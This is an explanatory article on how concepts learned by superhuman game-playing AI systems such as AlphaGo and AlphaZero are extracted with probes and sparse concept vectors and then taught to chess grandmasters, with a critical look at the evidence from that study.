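# Transferring concepts discovered by superhuman AI systems to human experts

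## What it means to learn a concept from a machine

A superhuman AI system performs a given task better than the best human experts. Such systems exist for chess, Go and poker, and increasingly for parts of mathematics and medicine. Many learned largely from their own practice, so they may have learned things that no expert knows. Researchers, players and doctors have tried to identify those things and teach them to people. The best-known example of such knowledge is a move in a Go match in March 2016.

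In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol and won four. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2016) called Lee the best player of the past decade. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone, on the fifth line from the edge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints the recollections of David Silver, a DeepMind researcher, who says that Go players learn from a young age to play this move only on the third or fourth line. In the LessWrong forum discussion *What was so great about Move 37*, one Go player remembers that the professional commentator Michael Redmond put the stone on his demonstration board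 and then moved it elsewhere, apparently assuming an input error. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply, according to *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026), and lost the game.

Accounts differ on how good move 37 was. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls it decisive. The main developer of KataGo, a later and stronger Go program, argues in the LessWrong discussion that it was not. According to the developer, modern programs' evaluations of the game change little around that point, Lee's reply was fine, and both sides had other moves that were about equally good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have exchanged one other pair of moves first and then played the same move. So move 37 was a strong move that experts did not at first understand, but it probably did not decide the game.

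Move 37 was also hard to learn from. In the 2023 talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Google DeepMind researcher Been Kim says that people can perhaps explain the move in retrospect, in pages of detail, but do not quite know how to generalise it. A player who memorises the move has learned where to put one stone in a position that will almost certainly never come up again. It would be more useful to understand why the stone was good there, well enough to recognise when a high shoulder hit is a mistake.

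### How these systems learn and choose

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Training gradually changes the weights until the final output is useful. The numbers in the middle layers are called the network's internal activations. They contain the information the network has computed about its input, but they have no labels, so a person looking at them sees only columns of numbers.

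AlphaGo used a policy network to give each possible move a probability and a value network to estimate the chance of winning from a position. In Dean's account of the training, the policy network first learned to predict about 30 million moves by strong human players on an online server. Playing on its own, it then won 11% of its games against Pachi, an older Go program. Next, it learned through self-play, in over a million games against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made its choices more likely if it had won and less likely if it had lost. Its win rate against Pachi rose to 85%. The value network learned from the positions and results of a further 30 million self-play games.

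Even then, the networks alone did not reach superhuman strength. AlphaGo also needed tree search, which means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing a move. A game of Go lasts around 150 moves with some 250 choices at each, so a complete search would have to cover roughly 10^360 positions. AlphaGo searched a tiny part of that tree, using the policy network to pick promising moves and the value network, together with quick simulated games, to score the positions they led to.

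DeepMind's later system AlphaGo Zero learned Go from self-play alone, without human games. AlphaZero did the same for chess and the Japanese game shogi, starting from only the rules. A system that has never seen a human game won't necessarily divide up the game as people do, so teaching people its concepts involves checking how far they overlap with the ones people already have.

For chess the usual measure of strength is the Elo rating, a number that each player's results push up or down. The gap between two players predicts the score between them. With a win counting as one point and a draw as half, player A's expected score per game against player B is

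1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400)).

A player rated 200 points higher is therefore expected to score about 76% of the available game points, and one rated 400 higher about 91%. Ratings make it easy to establish that a system is superhuman, but they don't identify what the stronger player knows that the weaker one doesn't.

### What only the machine knows

Kim pictures that difference as two overlapping circles. She presented the idea in a 2022 conference talk, described in AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022). *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a study of AlphaZero on which Kim also worked, expresses it in set notation. H is roughly what humans know, and M is what a machine knows. The overlap is what both know, H minus M is what only people know, and M minus H is what only the machine knows. Kim places move 37 in M minus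 H.

Kim compares learning a concept from a machine to translation. The Korean word *jeong* names a feeling somewhere between liking and love, never romantic, which grows only with time. A foreigner can't learn it by matching it to a word in their own language. They have to learn a good deal about Korean culture first, and so end up knowing more than before. On this view, most research into the workings of neural networks has instead forced what it finds into concepts humans already have. In one method that Kim helped develop, the researcher collects pictures of striped things, finds the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to stripes, and checks whether the network's classification of an image as a zebra depends on it. The method can therefore find only concepts that somebody already understands well enough to collect examples of them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in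 *Position*, have since proposed coining new words for machine concepts that existing vocabulary does not cover.

The circles are a simplification, partly because people do not all know the same things. KataGo's developer points out in the LessWrong discussion that a top professional also finds moves that most strong amateurs would never consider, and regards the programs as further along the same continuum. "New to humans" therefore has to mean new to the best experts at the time. The human circle also grows, and Silver says that Go players now regard the fifth-line shoulder hit as reasonable. But a gap remains, since Lantz reports in *go lives* that when Shin Jinseo, the top human player, recently beat KataGo two games to one, he did so with a two-stone handicap. Kim does not expect the circles ever to coincide, because there isn't time to learn all of M and some of it may be beyond present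 human intelligence.

Kim also expects surprising machine behaviour to come mostly from M minus H. This matters to overseers, the people responsible for judging whether an AI system's decisions are acceptable. Overseers who can learn the concepts behind a decision can judge the reasons for it, instead of having to rely on outcomes or another machine's assessment.

### Where superhuman performance comes from

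A system can beat every human without containing any knowledge that a human could learn from it. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman ability: sheer computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not yet have.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the standard example of a machine that won through computing power. It evaluated 200 million positions per second, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*. Early chess engines (programs that play or analyse the game) got their chess knowledge from people and were superhuman because of how far they could calculate. A person can't learn to calculate that far. A player can memorize such an engine's evaluation of one position, but will need to consult the engine again for the next.

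Move 37 looks more like a new use of a known idea. The shoulder hit is an ordinary shape that every serious player knows, and AlphaGo played it one line higher than was customary. KataGo's developer says that the continuations are not especially complicated to work out. The hard part is judging whether the resulting shapes will be worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves, and professionals in 2016 did not sense that they could be. AlphaGo Zero's opening patterns are a better example of new ideas. Silver recalls that during training the system rediscovered the corner sequences that human players had refined over many centuries, then abandoned some of them for sequences that no one had played. Professionals now study these new sequences.

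The boundaries are blurred in practice, and Schut and colleagues treat new uses and new ideas together as superhuman knowledge. Calculation can't always be separated from knowledge either. Dean explains that DeepMind's widely repeated estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37 came from the policy AlphaGo had learned from human games. That policy also proposed the moves to search, so AlphaGo needed its search and its estimates of winning chances to choose a move that the policy rated as so unlikely. A recent KataGo network gives the same move a probability of about 25% before any search. These are different programs, so the comparison can't show how AlphaGo itself arrived at the move. But it suggests that a move one system found with the help of calculation can be one that another system learns as a pattern and chooses without search. A person might also learn to recognise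 such a pattern.

New uses and new ideas are therefore candidates for teaching, while raw calculation is a candidate only where it exposes a regularity that people can use without repeating the calculation. The teaching need not be verbal. KataGo's developer doubts that anyone could give a practical verbal explanation of move 37 that did more than stop further questions. If today's professionals judge such positions differently, the developer thinks this is mainly because of practice and feedback with strong programs.

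### Concepts and transfer

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning information that helps to solve a task, with anything irrelevant removed. For example, a person who understands what a beak is can use that concept to identify birds, including birds they have never seen. Transfer therefore means that a person learns a concept from a machine and can then apply it to new cases without the machine's help.

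Following advice is one of several things that are easy to mistake for transfer. AIhub describes an experiment in which people played a cooking game while a machine told them what to do, sometimes with a purpose ("chop tomatoes for the pasta sauce") and sometimes without. Advice given with a purpose still helped when some of it was wrong. But while the advice continues, the score measures how well the person and the machine perform together, so the experimenter has to test the person without the machine to find out what they have learned.

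A person can still use a copied answer without the machine, but only in the case it came from. An amateur in the LessWrong discussion says that certain opening variations have almost disappeared from games at their level because amateurs have heard that these are now considered bad, although they lack the skill to understand every nuance of why. The change may have improved their play in those openings, but it would not help them with an unfamiliar one.

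Trusting a verified result is also different from learning a concept, though it is often sensible. A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. A mathematician who sees that a machine's proof has passed this check has excellent grounds for believing the result, but may still have no idea how to prove another theorem.

A correct answer doesn't establish that someone has grasped the concept behind it. Schut and colleagues gave chess grandmasters positions that shared a concept found in AlphaZero, showed them AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and then tested them on new positions that called for the same concept. One concept involved using an advantage in space while behind in material. In an early position where White was a pawn down, a grandmaster chose to advance the g-pawn to g4, which counted as correct because it matched AlphaZero's move.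 After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster said they had concentrated mainly on making a different pawn advance work and had missed one of the queen moves in the plan. Later, in a new position from the same concept, the same grandmaster chose a different move from AlphaZero's. The first answer, given before any teaching, is evidence that a very strong player could find g4, but it leaves open whether the player understood the idea connecting that move to those in the other positions.

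### Four questions for every case

Four questions help distinguish transfer from results that only resemble it. Was the concept new to humans? Were the learners tested on cases they had not seen before? Was there a comparison group? Was success judged against anything other than the machine's own answer?

Novelty matters because a lesson can succeed by reminding experts of something they already knew, which is good coaching but teaches them nothing from M minus H. Novelty is also hard to establish, since nobody has a list of everything that grandmasters or radiologists know. Testing experts on unseen cases ensures that they aren't just recalling answers. Kim likens this to teaching mathematics, where the teacher sets a problem that was not in the lesson. The new cases must depend on the same concept but differ enough from the old ones that a remembered answer won't work.

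People also improve for reasons unrelated to the lesson. They may warm up, get used to the format, or happen to get easier problems later. After AlphaGo's five games against Lee, Hassabis quoted a professional commentator who felt that their own Go had improved in a week. The commentator may have improved, but to find out whether AlphaGo's moves were responsible, one would need a comparison with similar players who had spent the week on an equally absorbing match between two humans.

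In the chess example, a move counted as correct only if AlphaZero chose it. A superhuman system usually chooses a good move, but there may be other good ones. KataGo would have delayed move 37 by one exchange, and its developer thinks other moves were about as strong. A test that accepts only one program's answer penalizes players who find an equally good alternative, and gives full credit to players who have learned to predict the program's habits, including any bad ones. Games against other opponents avoid this problem, as does checking a diagnosis against a tissue sample in medicine or using a proof checker in mathematics.

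## How concepts were extracted from AlphaZero

AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so its network might have contained nothing that a chess player would recognise. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues therefore started by looking for concepts that players already had. They reasoned that if the network's activations bore no relation to those concepts, deeper study would probably not be worthwhile. They found many correspondences, and closed the 2022 journal version by asking whether researchers could also learn something new. Schut and colleagues, five of whose six members had worked on the earlier study, took up that question.

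### Probing for concepts people already have

A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to read a concept off a network's activations. The researcher needs many positions for which the value of the concept is already known, for example whether the side to move still has both bishops. The network processes each position with its own weights frozen, and the researcher records the activations z at one layer. Training then finds a list of weights w and a constant b for which

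w·z + b

comes as close as possible to the known values. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. For yes-or-no concepts, a further function turns the sum into a probability. The researcher then tries the probe on new positions. If it does well there, the activations must contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can pick up, and w is a concept vector: a direction in the network's activations that stands for the concept.

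McGrath and colleagues took their positions from 100,000 games in the ChessBase archive. They labelled them using parts of the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and 116 functions of their own for features such as forks, pins and contested files. Each of the 20 layers in the main trunk of AlphaZero's network has 16,384 activations, so many that a probe can find accidental patterns. They therefore penalised large weights, which pushes most weights to zero, and compared the results with those of probes trained on the raw input and on random values.

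The probes could predict many concepts from the network's activations. For Stockfish's overall score of a position, they reached an r² above 0.75 after ten layers, once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 steps. An r² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. A probe could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network looks at least a little ahead before any tree search begins. When McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from piece counts alone, the fitted piece values approached those that beginners learn.

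The match was incomplete, particularly in the later layers. Accuracy stopped rising around layer 10 for most concepts, and it fell after that for threats and material imbalance. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may use such information and then discard it, or keep it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. They also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which splits activations into recurring components without labels. Most of the components it found in later layers remained unexplained.

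Probing can't explain them either because, like the method that looks for stripes, it finds only concepts that people can already label. But the probe's mistakes can offer hints. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. They attribute this to a difference in design. Stockfish searches further during exchanges, so its basic score can ignore a capture that is about to happen, while AlphaZero's network has to account for it. Nobody had labelled that difference in advance, but people still had to recognise what the positions had in common, so this approach only works for patterns they can already see.

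Even a very accurate probe may have found some other quantity that usually accompanies the concept. The probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information when choosing a move. Researchers could test this by changing the activations and seeing what happens to the move, but McGrath and colleagues warn that this may push the network into states it would never normally enter.

### Replacing labels with AlphaZero's own choices

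Schut and colleagues instead used AlphaZero's preferred moves to identify where a concept was present. They compared two late versions whose ratings differed by 75 Elo points, enough for the stronger to score about 61% against the weaker. From AlphaZero's games, they kept the positions in which the two versions' policies favored different moves. In the 2023 preprint, 1,308 games yielded 3,974 such positions. These differences probably reflect things AlphaZero learned late in training, which are more likely to be complex, although people may already know them.

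For each position, the researchers ran AlphaZero's tree search, which more often visits the continuations it rates as promising. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, gives an example in which White has the queen and rooks lined up against a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with the rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board, which was the only plan that kept White's advantage.

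The method contrasts the line the search chose with a weaker line from the same search. The network processes every position along both lines, giving activations z⁺ₜ at step t of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ at step t of the weaker one. If AlphaZero chose its line because it increases something, then some direction v in the activations should score the chosen line higher all the way along. The method looks for the simplest such direction:

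minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t.

‖v‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v. Minimising it tends to set most entries to exactly zero, so v depends on only a few activations. Schut and colleagues use this to implement the part of their definition that requires a concept to contain nothing irrelevant.

A plan may also work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, in which case the researchers reverse the inequality. When a concept matters only to the player carrying out the plan, they compare every second position. They ignore pairs of lines that the search rated and visited about equally, because the choice between them may be arbitrary. They also add weaker lines that branch off one or more moves later, because each extra comparison rules out some vectors that fitted by accident.

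Suppose that a layer had only three activations and the plan only two steps:

| Step | Chosen line | Weaker line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 2, 1) | (3, 1, 2) | (2, 1, −1) |
| 2 | (6, 1, 3) | (4, 2, 3) | (2, −1, 0) |

Taken literally, the formula has a useless solution: v = (0, 0, 0) scores both lines equally and has the smallest possible norm. A calculation therefore needs a margin. Let the chosen line have to score at least 1 point higher at each step. Writing v as (a, b, c), the two conditions are

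2a + b − c ≥ 1 and 2a − b ≥ 1.

Adding the two conditions gives 4a − c ≥ 2. The solution with the smallest L1 norm is a = 0.5 with b and c at zero, which also meets both original conditions, so v = (0.5, 0, 0). With this v, the chosen line scores 2.5 at step 1 and 3 at step 2, while the weaker line scores 1.5 and 2. Scoring by the second activation alone would put the chosen line ahead at step 1 but behind at step 2. Minimising the sum of squares instead of the L1 norm would give roughly (0.48, −0.05, −0.10), which separates the lines just as well but uses all three activations.

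The real problem is much less constrained, because v has 16,384 entries at layer 19 and one plan supplies comparatively few inequalities. A huge number of vectors will satisfy them, and the one with the smallest norm may describe only the position it came from. Schut and colleagues therefore searched for other positions in which the same vector also scores the chosen line above a weaker one at every step. They call these positions the concept's prototypes, and used them to test the vectors and later to teach people.

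They also tried the method on concepts that already had labels, and report that it found high-quality vectors from little data. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support from a different network. It adapted the sparse vectors to a 270-million-parameter chess program that plays at grandmaster level without tree search. On six concepts that experts had labelled, such as knight outposts and control of the centre, the vectors were right 77% to 86% of the time. Logistic regression, a standard linear probe, did worse on all six. So the basic technique can recover concepts when people know what they are looking for. Unlabelled plans are harder because there is no answer to check the vector against.

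### Where AlphaZero's games contain something extra

To decide which layers to search for new concepts, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. For each layer, they then computed the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions in a set of vectors. For example, if every vector is a weighted sum of the same two, the rank is at most 2, however many vectors there are.

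| Layer | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, the end of the network's main trunk, the activations from AlphaZero's games span 412 more dimensions than those from human games, an increase of about 5%. At layer 23, which helps produce the policy, they span 227 more, an increase of about 3.5%. Schut and colleagues considered whether a greater variety of positions in AlphaZero's games could explain the higher rank (the number of dimensions spanned), but that would be expected to raise the rank at the input too, where it is slightly lower. They concentrated on layers 19 and 23.

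This is fairly indirect evidence for new concepts. Schut and colleagues call the rank only an informal proxy for their number. Any independent variation in the activations raises the rank, whether or not it helps anyone play chess. The extra directions could include new concepts, but the rank doesn't show that any particular direction is a concept.

### Can another network learn it?

The search produced far more vectors than a grandmaster could be shown, and many represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues first kept only the vectors that could be used to teach another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could already play chess but had not learned the concept. For each concept, they picked the latest saved version that chose the same move as the finished AlphaZero in fewer than 20% of the concept's prototypes.

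The researchers randomly split the prototypes into a training set and a test set. They trained the student on the training set to match the fully trained AlphaZero's move probabilities, then counted how often it chose AlphaZero's top move on the test set. Because training on any positions with a much stronger player's moves might help, they also trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control.

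The students who learned from prototypes did considerably better on the concept's test positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that would have required between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. The preprint gave a range of 10,000 to 100,000. They also did better than the other students on random positions, which suggests that the prototypes were useful for teaching but that some of the benefit came from general chess knowledge rather than the particular concept.

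This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, though not all of them were necessarily unteachable. Schut and colleagues report the figure together with the 20% rule for choosing a student, and don't say how many candidates failed for lack of a suitable student and how many because the lessons didn't work.

The students were also weak players. The published learning curves start from AlphaZero after 16,000 training steps. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the probing study, examined games by an AlphaZero version from that stage and found that it had only a crude understanding of what the pieces were worth. It lost all 100 of its games against the version from 32,000 steps. The two studies may have used different training runs, but a student at this stage probably had a lot of elementary chess left to learn. Its progress shows that a vector picks out consistent lessons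 that are useful to a weak player, but not whether those lessons would be useful to a grandmaster.

### Is it missing from human games?

The second filter compares each remaining vector with the directions that occur in human games and in AlphaZero's. For each set of games, Schut and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding a small set of perpendicular directions that describes a large table of numbers. They then rebuilt the concept vector as well as they could from the first k directions of each set:

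novelty = error using human directions − error using AlphaZero's directions.

For example, suppose the vector is (3, 4), k is 1, the leading human direction is horizontal and AlphaZero's is vertical. Reconstructing the vector from the human direction leaves an error of 4, while using AlphaZero's leaves an error of 3, so the novelty score is positive. Schut and colleagues kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every value of k they tried. Using the same k for both sets was important because AlphaZero's higher rank would otherwise have given it more directions to use in the reconstruction.

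The novelty filter removed a further 27.1% of what was left. Of 1,000 candidates, then, 24 would pass the teachability filter and between 17 and 18 would pass both:

0.024 × 0.729 = 0.0175, or about 1.75%.

The journal version left both percentages and all the ranks unchanged from the preprint.

### What the method takes for granted

The procedure assumes that a concept corresponds to a straight direction in the activations. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, but defend it by pointing to the many concepts researchers have found this way in other networks. They accept that they will have missed any concepts stored differently. Such concepts may be most common in the late layers. McGrath and colleagues had seen some human concepts fade there, and Lomasov and colleagues found the same in their own network, where probe accuracy fell from about 80–85% in the early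 layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's representations become alien as it gets closer to choosing a move. That is possible, but the drop also fits the earlier explanations that the network has finished with the concept or has stored it in a form the probes could not read.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested whether concept vectors found in ordinary chess work in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start so that memorised openings don't help. They had experts label 240 Chess960 positions, and the vectors were less accurate on these. For knight outposts, accuracy dropped from 84% to 72%. The abstract gives the general drop as 10–20%, but the paper's detailed results show falls of about 1.5 to 12 percentage points. The sparse vectors were still 71% to 77% accurate, which suggests that a good part of each concept carried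 over. The network plays Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess, so some loss was to be expected.

The method also assumes that one concept explains each plan. A good plan may gain space, protect the king and prepare a sacrifice, so a vector that separates it from a weaker plan could mix these concepts. The vector could also be very general. AlphaZero chooses lines with a good predicted outcome, so a vector that represents only "White is doing well" might satisfy the inequalities in many positions. The comparison with random lessons offers some protection, since the prototypes of such a vague concept should teach no more than other good positions.

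Newer methods try to separate the mixtures. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) explains that networks store more features than they have activations by letting the features overlap. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions without labels and rebuilds each set of activations from just a few of them. *Chessformer* (2026) applies a related tool, the transcoder, to Maia-3, a chess engine trained to predict human moves. Many of the resulting features correspond to tactics such as forks and pins, and respond most strongly on the squares involved. Seeing these squares should make it much easier to work out what an unfamiliar feature means.

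But researchers still rely heavily on known concepts to judge these dictionaries. *Playing Dumb* (2026) extracts 16,384 features from each of the two main blocks of the earlier engine Maia-2, and measures how well the best of them match 93 labelled chess concepts. This is a sensible check on quality, but it is little help in judging features that match none of those concepts. Engines that imitate people, as Maia-2 does, are also unlikely to contain ideas that people lack. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, is a more promising place to look for them.

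A further difficulty is that Leela's network does some calculation of its own. Jenner and colleagues found in 2024 that it learns to look ahead, according to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026). *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) investigates this by activation patching, which involves altering a position, copying activations between the altered and original runs, and seeing how the network's output changes. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) instead reads off move probabilities after each of the network's 15 layers, and concludes that learned preferences can override the look-ahead. A direction found in a late layer of such a network may therefore represent the result of a short calculation. A person who learned to recognise the positions where it applies might still have to do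 the calculation to find the move.

The biggest assumption is that concepts that are novel by these measurements are also new to people. Both sets of games pass through AlphaZero's network, so the filter compares human play as AlphaZero represents it, not as grandmasters understand it. It also covers only what grandmasters have played. An idea they know well could pass the filter if they rarely use it, because good opponents prevent it or because it is too risky under time pressure. A new combination of familiar ideas could fail the filter if the network represents the resulting positions much like ordinary ones.

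Schut and colleagues point out that almost any complex idea in chess is related to a known one, such as a sacrifice or a long-term weakness, but may still be new in how it applies to a certain kind of position. Describing it in words makes it sound more familiar than it is, because the words refer to existing ideas. Their method represents each concept as a vector, without a description, so they graphed the vector's connections to labelled concepts to get some sense of what it meant. One discovered concept was linked to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links place it in a familiar area of chess but don't reveal what AlphaZero does there that a grandmaster would not, so the researchers had to show the positions to grandmasters to find out.

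## What four chess grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's concepts

Schut and colleagues tested 13 of the concepts that survived their filters on four of the world's best chess players: Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion; Hou Yifan, a former women's world champion; Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, a former world champion in blitz, a fast form of chess; and Dommaraju Gukesh, who won the world title in December 2024, after the study.

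The researchers wanted top grandmasters because they suspected that only people at the limit of human chess knowledge could learn something beyond it. They cite the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone between what a learner can do alone and what they can do with help from someone more capable. The researchers hoped some of AlphaZero's knowledge would fall into that zone for these players.

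Three players worked on three concepts each and one worked on four, and no two players shared a concept. The study had three phases. In phase 1, each player received 12 or 16 positions, chose a move in each and summarised their thinking. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. In phase 2, the players went through the same positions again with the continuations that AlphaZero's search preferred. In phase 3, they solved new positions that illustrated the same concepts. The design called for four positions per concept in phase 1 and four more in phase 3.

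The players saw no labels for the concepts at any stage, so they had to work out what the positions had in common. Schut and colleagues left out verbal explanations because a generated description could introduce errors that AlphaZero's moves could not. The format was also familiar, since chess coaches often teach an idea through a set of puzzles on one theme.

### Eleven more correct answers

The preprint gave the four grandmasters' results as percentages, which rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42%, and 38% to 44%. The journal version gives the number of puzzles these percentages are based on.

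| Player | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Additional correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | 11 |

The fourth player's final score differs from the preprint's 44% because the journal version counts 15 puzzles in the last phase instead of 16. The journal version doesn't name the players, so readers can't tell whose score is whose.

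All four grandmasters improved, which would happen by chance about one time in 16 if each score were equally likely to rise or fall. The pooled scores are somewhat stronger evidence that the lessons helped. They rose from 13 of 52 correct to 24 of 51, and a gap that wide would occur about 2% of the time if the lessons made no difference and the answers were independent. But five of the 11 additional correct answers came from the player who started with none. Without that player, the totals are 13 of 40 and 19 of 39, and a gap that wide would occur by chance about 14% of the time.

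Schut and colleagues also report the results by concept. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. The reported standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to move an average, is 0.12, so the gain would be about seven standard errors above zero.

The counts don't fit a standard error that small. The gains would be most evenly spread if five concepts went up by two puzzles, three went up by one and two went down by one. Even then, the standard error would be about 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. That is still statistically significant by the usual convention, but it is much weaker evidence than the published figure would provide.

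### A pawn move that makes a sacrifice work

Schut and colleagues work through two phase 1 positions that share a concept. In the first, on White's ninth move, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural choice that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5. Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. The position is now the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6, so White seems to have given Black a free move.

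The pawn matters a few moves later. Black castles, the players exchange knights in the centre, and White's queen captures a pawn on d4. Black then moves a knight to g4, which opens a line from Black's bishop to the queen. White takes the knight with a pawn instead of saving the queen. Black's bishop captures the queen, and White's bishop recaptures. White has given up a queen, conventionally worth nine points, mainly for a knight and a bishop, which are worth six together. White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

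In the second position, AlphaZero moved White's queen to d2, and the grandmaster again chose something else. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster explained that the queen move stops a black knight from advancing, protects a pawn and prepares to push the b-pawn. In AlphaZero's main line, White makes that push five moves later. The pawn had been shielding White's king, and Black's queen takes it with check, but White comes out ahead. The grandmaster called the plan "not natural".

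Schut and colleagues say both positions involve a quiet move that improves a piece and prepares an unusual long-term sacrifice. Grandmasters already know that quiet moves can prepare sacrifices, so this description leaves out whatever might be new. The researchers concede that it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common, or what makes them a distinct concept for AlphaZero. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles in phase 1 and two of the four new ones in phase 3. AlphaZero's lines may well have helped, but two correct answers can't show whether the player had found the connection between the positions.

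By contrast, the grandmaster described earlier, who advanced the g-pawn to g4, found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed a related one afterwards. This counts as a decline in the scores, but the player may have understood the first plan better by then and still not recognised that a similar plan suited the second position. With only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one such answer changes a concept's score by 25 percentage points.

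### Why grandmasters chose other moves

Schut and colleagues think that people and AlphaZero differ mainly in which ideas they associate with which positions. Grandmasters have learned that certain positions call for certain plans, so they don't have to consider every option. AlphaZero built its own associations from scratch. If Schut and colleagues are right, its concepts may consist largely of familiar ideas in positions where a grandmaster would not look for them.

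They point to several differences in style. AlphaZero puts less weight on material, as in the queen sacrifice, and switches more readily between the two sides of the board, as in the earlier example where its queen retreats to c1. That plan is slow and gives Black time to respond, but AlphaZero will play slowly as long as it keeps its advantage.

AlphaZero also makes no allowance for human error. Its training rewarded it for results against itself, an opponent that doesn't get tired or short of time. A grandmaster plays against people, and can reasonably choose a slightly worse move that sets the opponent harder problems. They might also avoid AlphaZero's queen sacrifice because it requires accurate play afterwards. So a player who picks a different move from AlphaZero does not necessarily lack a concept, and copying AlphaZero's move would not necessarily improve their tournament results.

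This account fits the published examples, but it is an interpretation of a few moves. The researchers present it as a conjecture, and the scores don't test it.

### Other reasons the scores could have risen

The study's best feature is its use of new positions in phase 3, so a player could not score by remembering an answer from phase 2. Schut and colleagues also split the puzzles between the two phases at random, rather than saving the easier ones for phase 3. But a random split of so few puzzles can still be uneven, and they list differences in difficulty among the factors that may have affected the scores.

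A random split also doesn't control for changes in the players. In phase 1, they missed three quarters of the puzzles. In phase 2, they repeatedly saw that AlphaZero preferred a less obvious move. A player could conclude that the natural move is usually wrong in this test and start looking for stranger ones. That would raise the player's score in phase 3 even if they hadn't understood a particular concept.

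The researchers raise this possibility and argue that a dozen surprising puzzles should influence top players less than weaker ones, because top players already look for non-obvious ideas routinely. This is plausible, but the players still had to guess what kind of move the test required, and even an expert can get better at that.

A comparison group would have helped to separate the two effects. Schut and colleagues had one for the networks they taught, but not for the grandmasters. More grandmasters would have been hard to find, but the four could have served as their own comparison. Each could have seen AlphaZero's lines for only half of their concepts and then solved new puzzles on all of them. If scores rose equally on both halves, the players had probably learned something general about AlphaZero or the test. A larger rise on the concepts they had studied would suggest that the lessons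 on those concepts had helped.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes another chess experiment, which taught people forks and pins, two basic attacking tactics, by recommending the best moves in practice puzzles. Some learners received no explanation with the moves, some received a useful one, and some received a placebo. The placebo condition tests whether the content of an explanation helps or whether people simply do better when given something to read. For grandmasters, an equivalent placebo might be AlphaZero's lines from positions unrelated to the concept.

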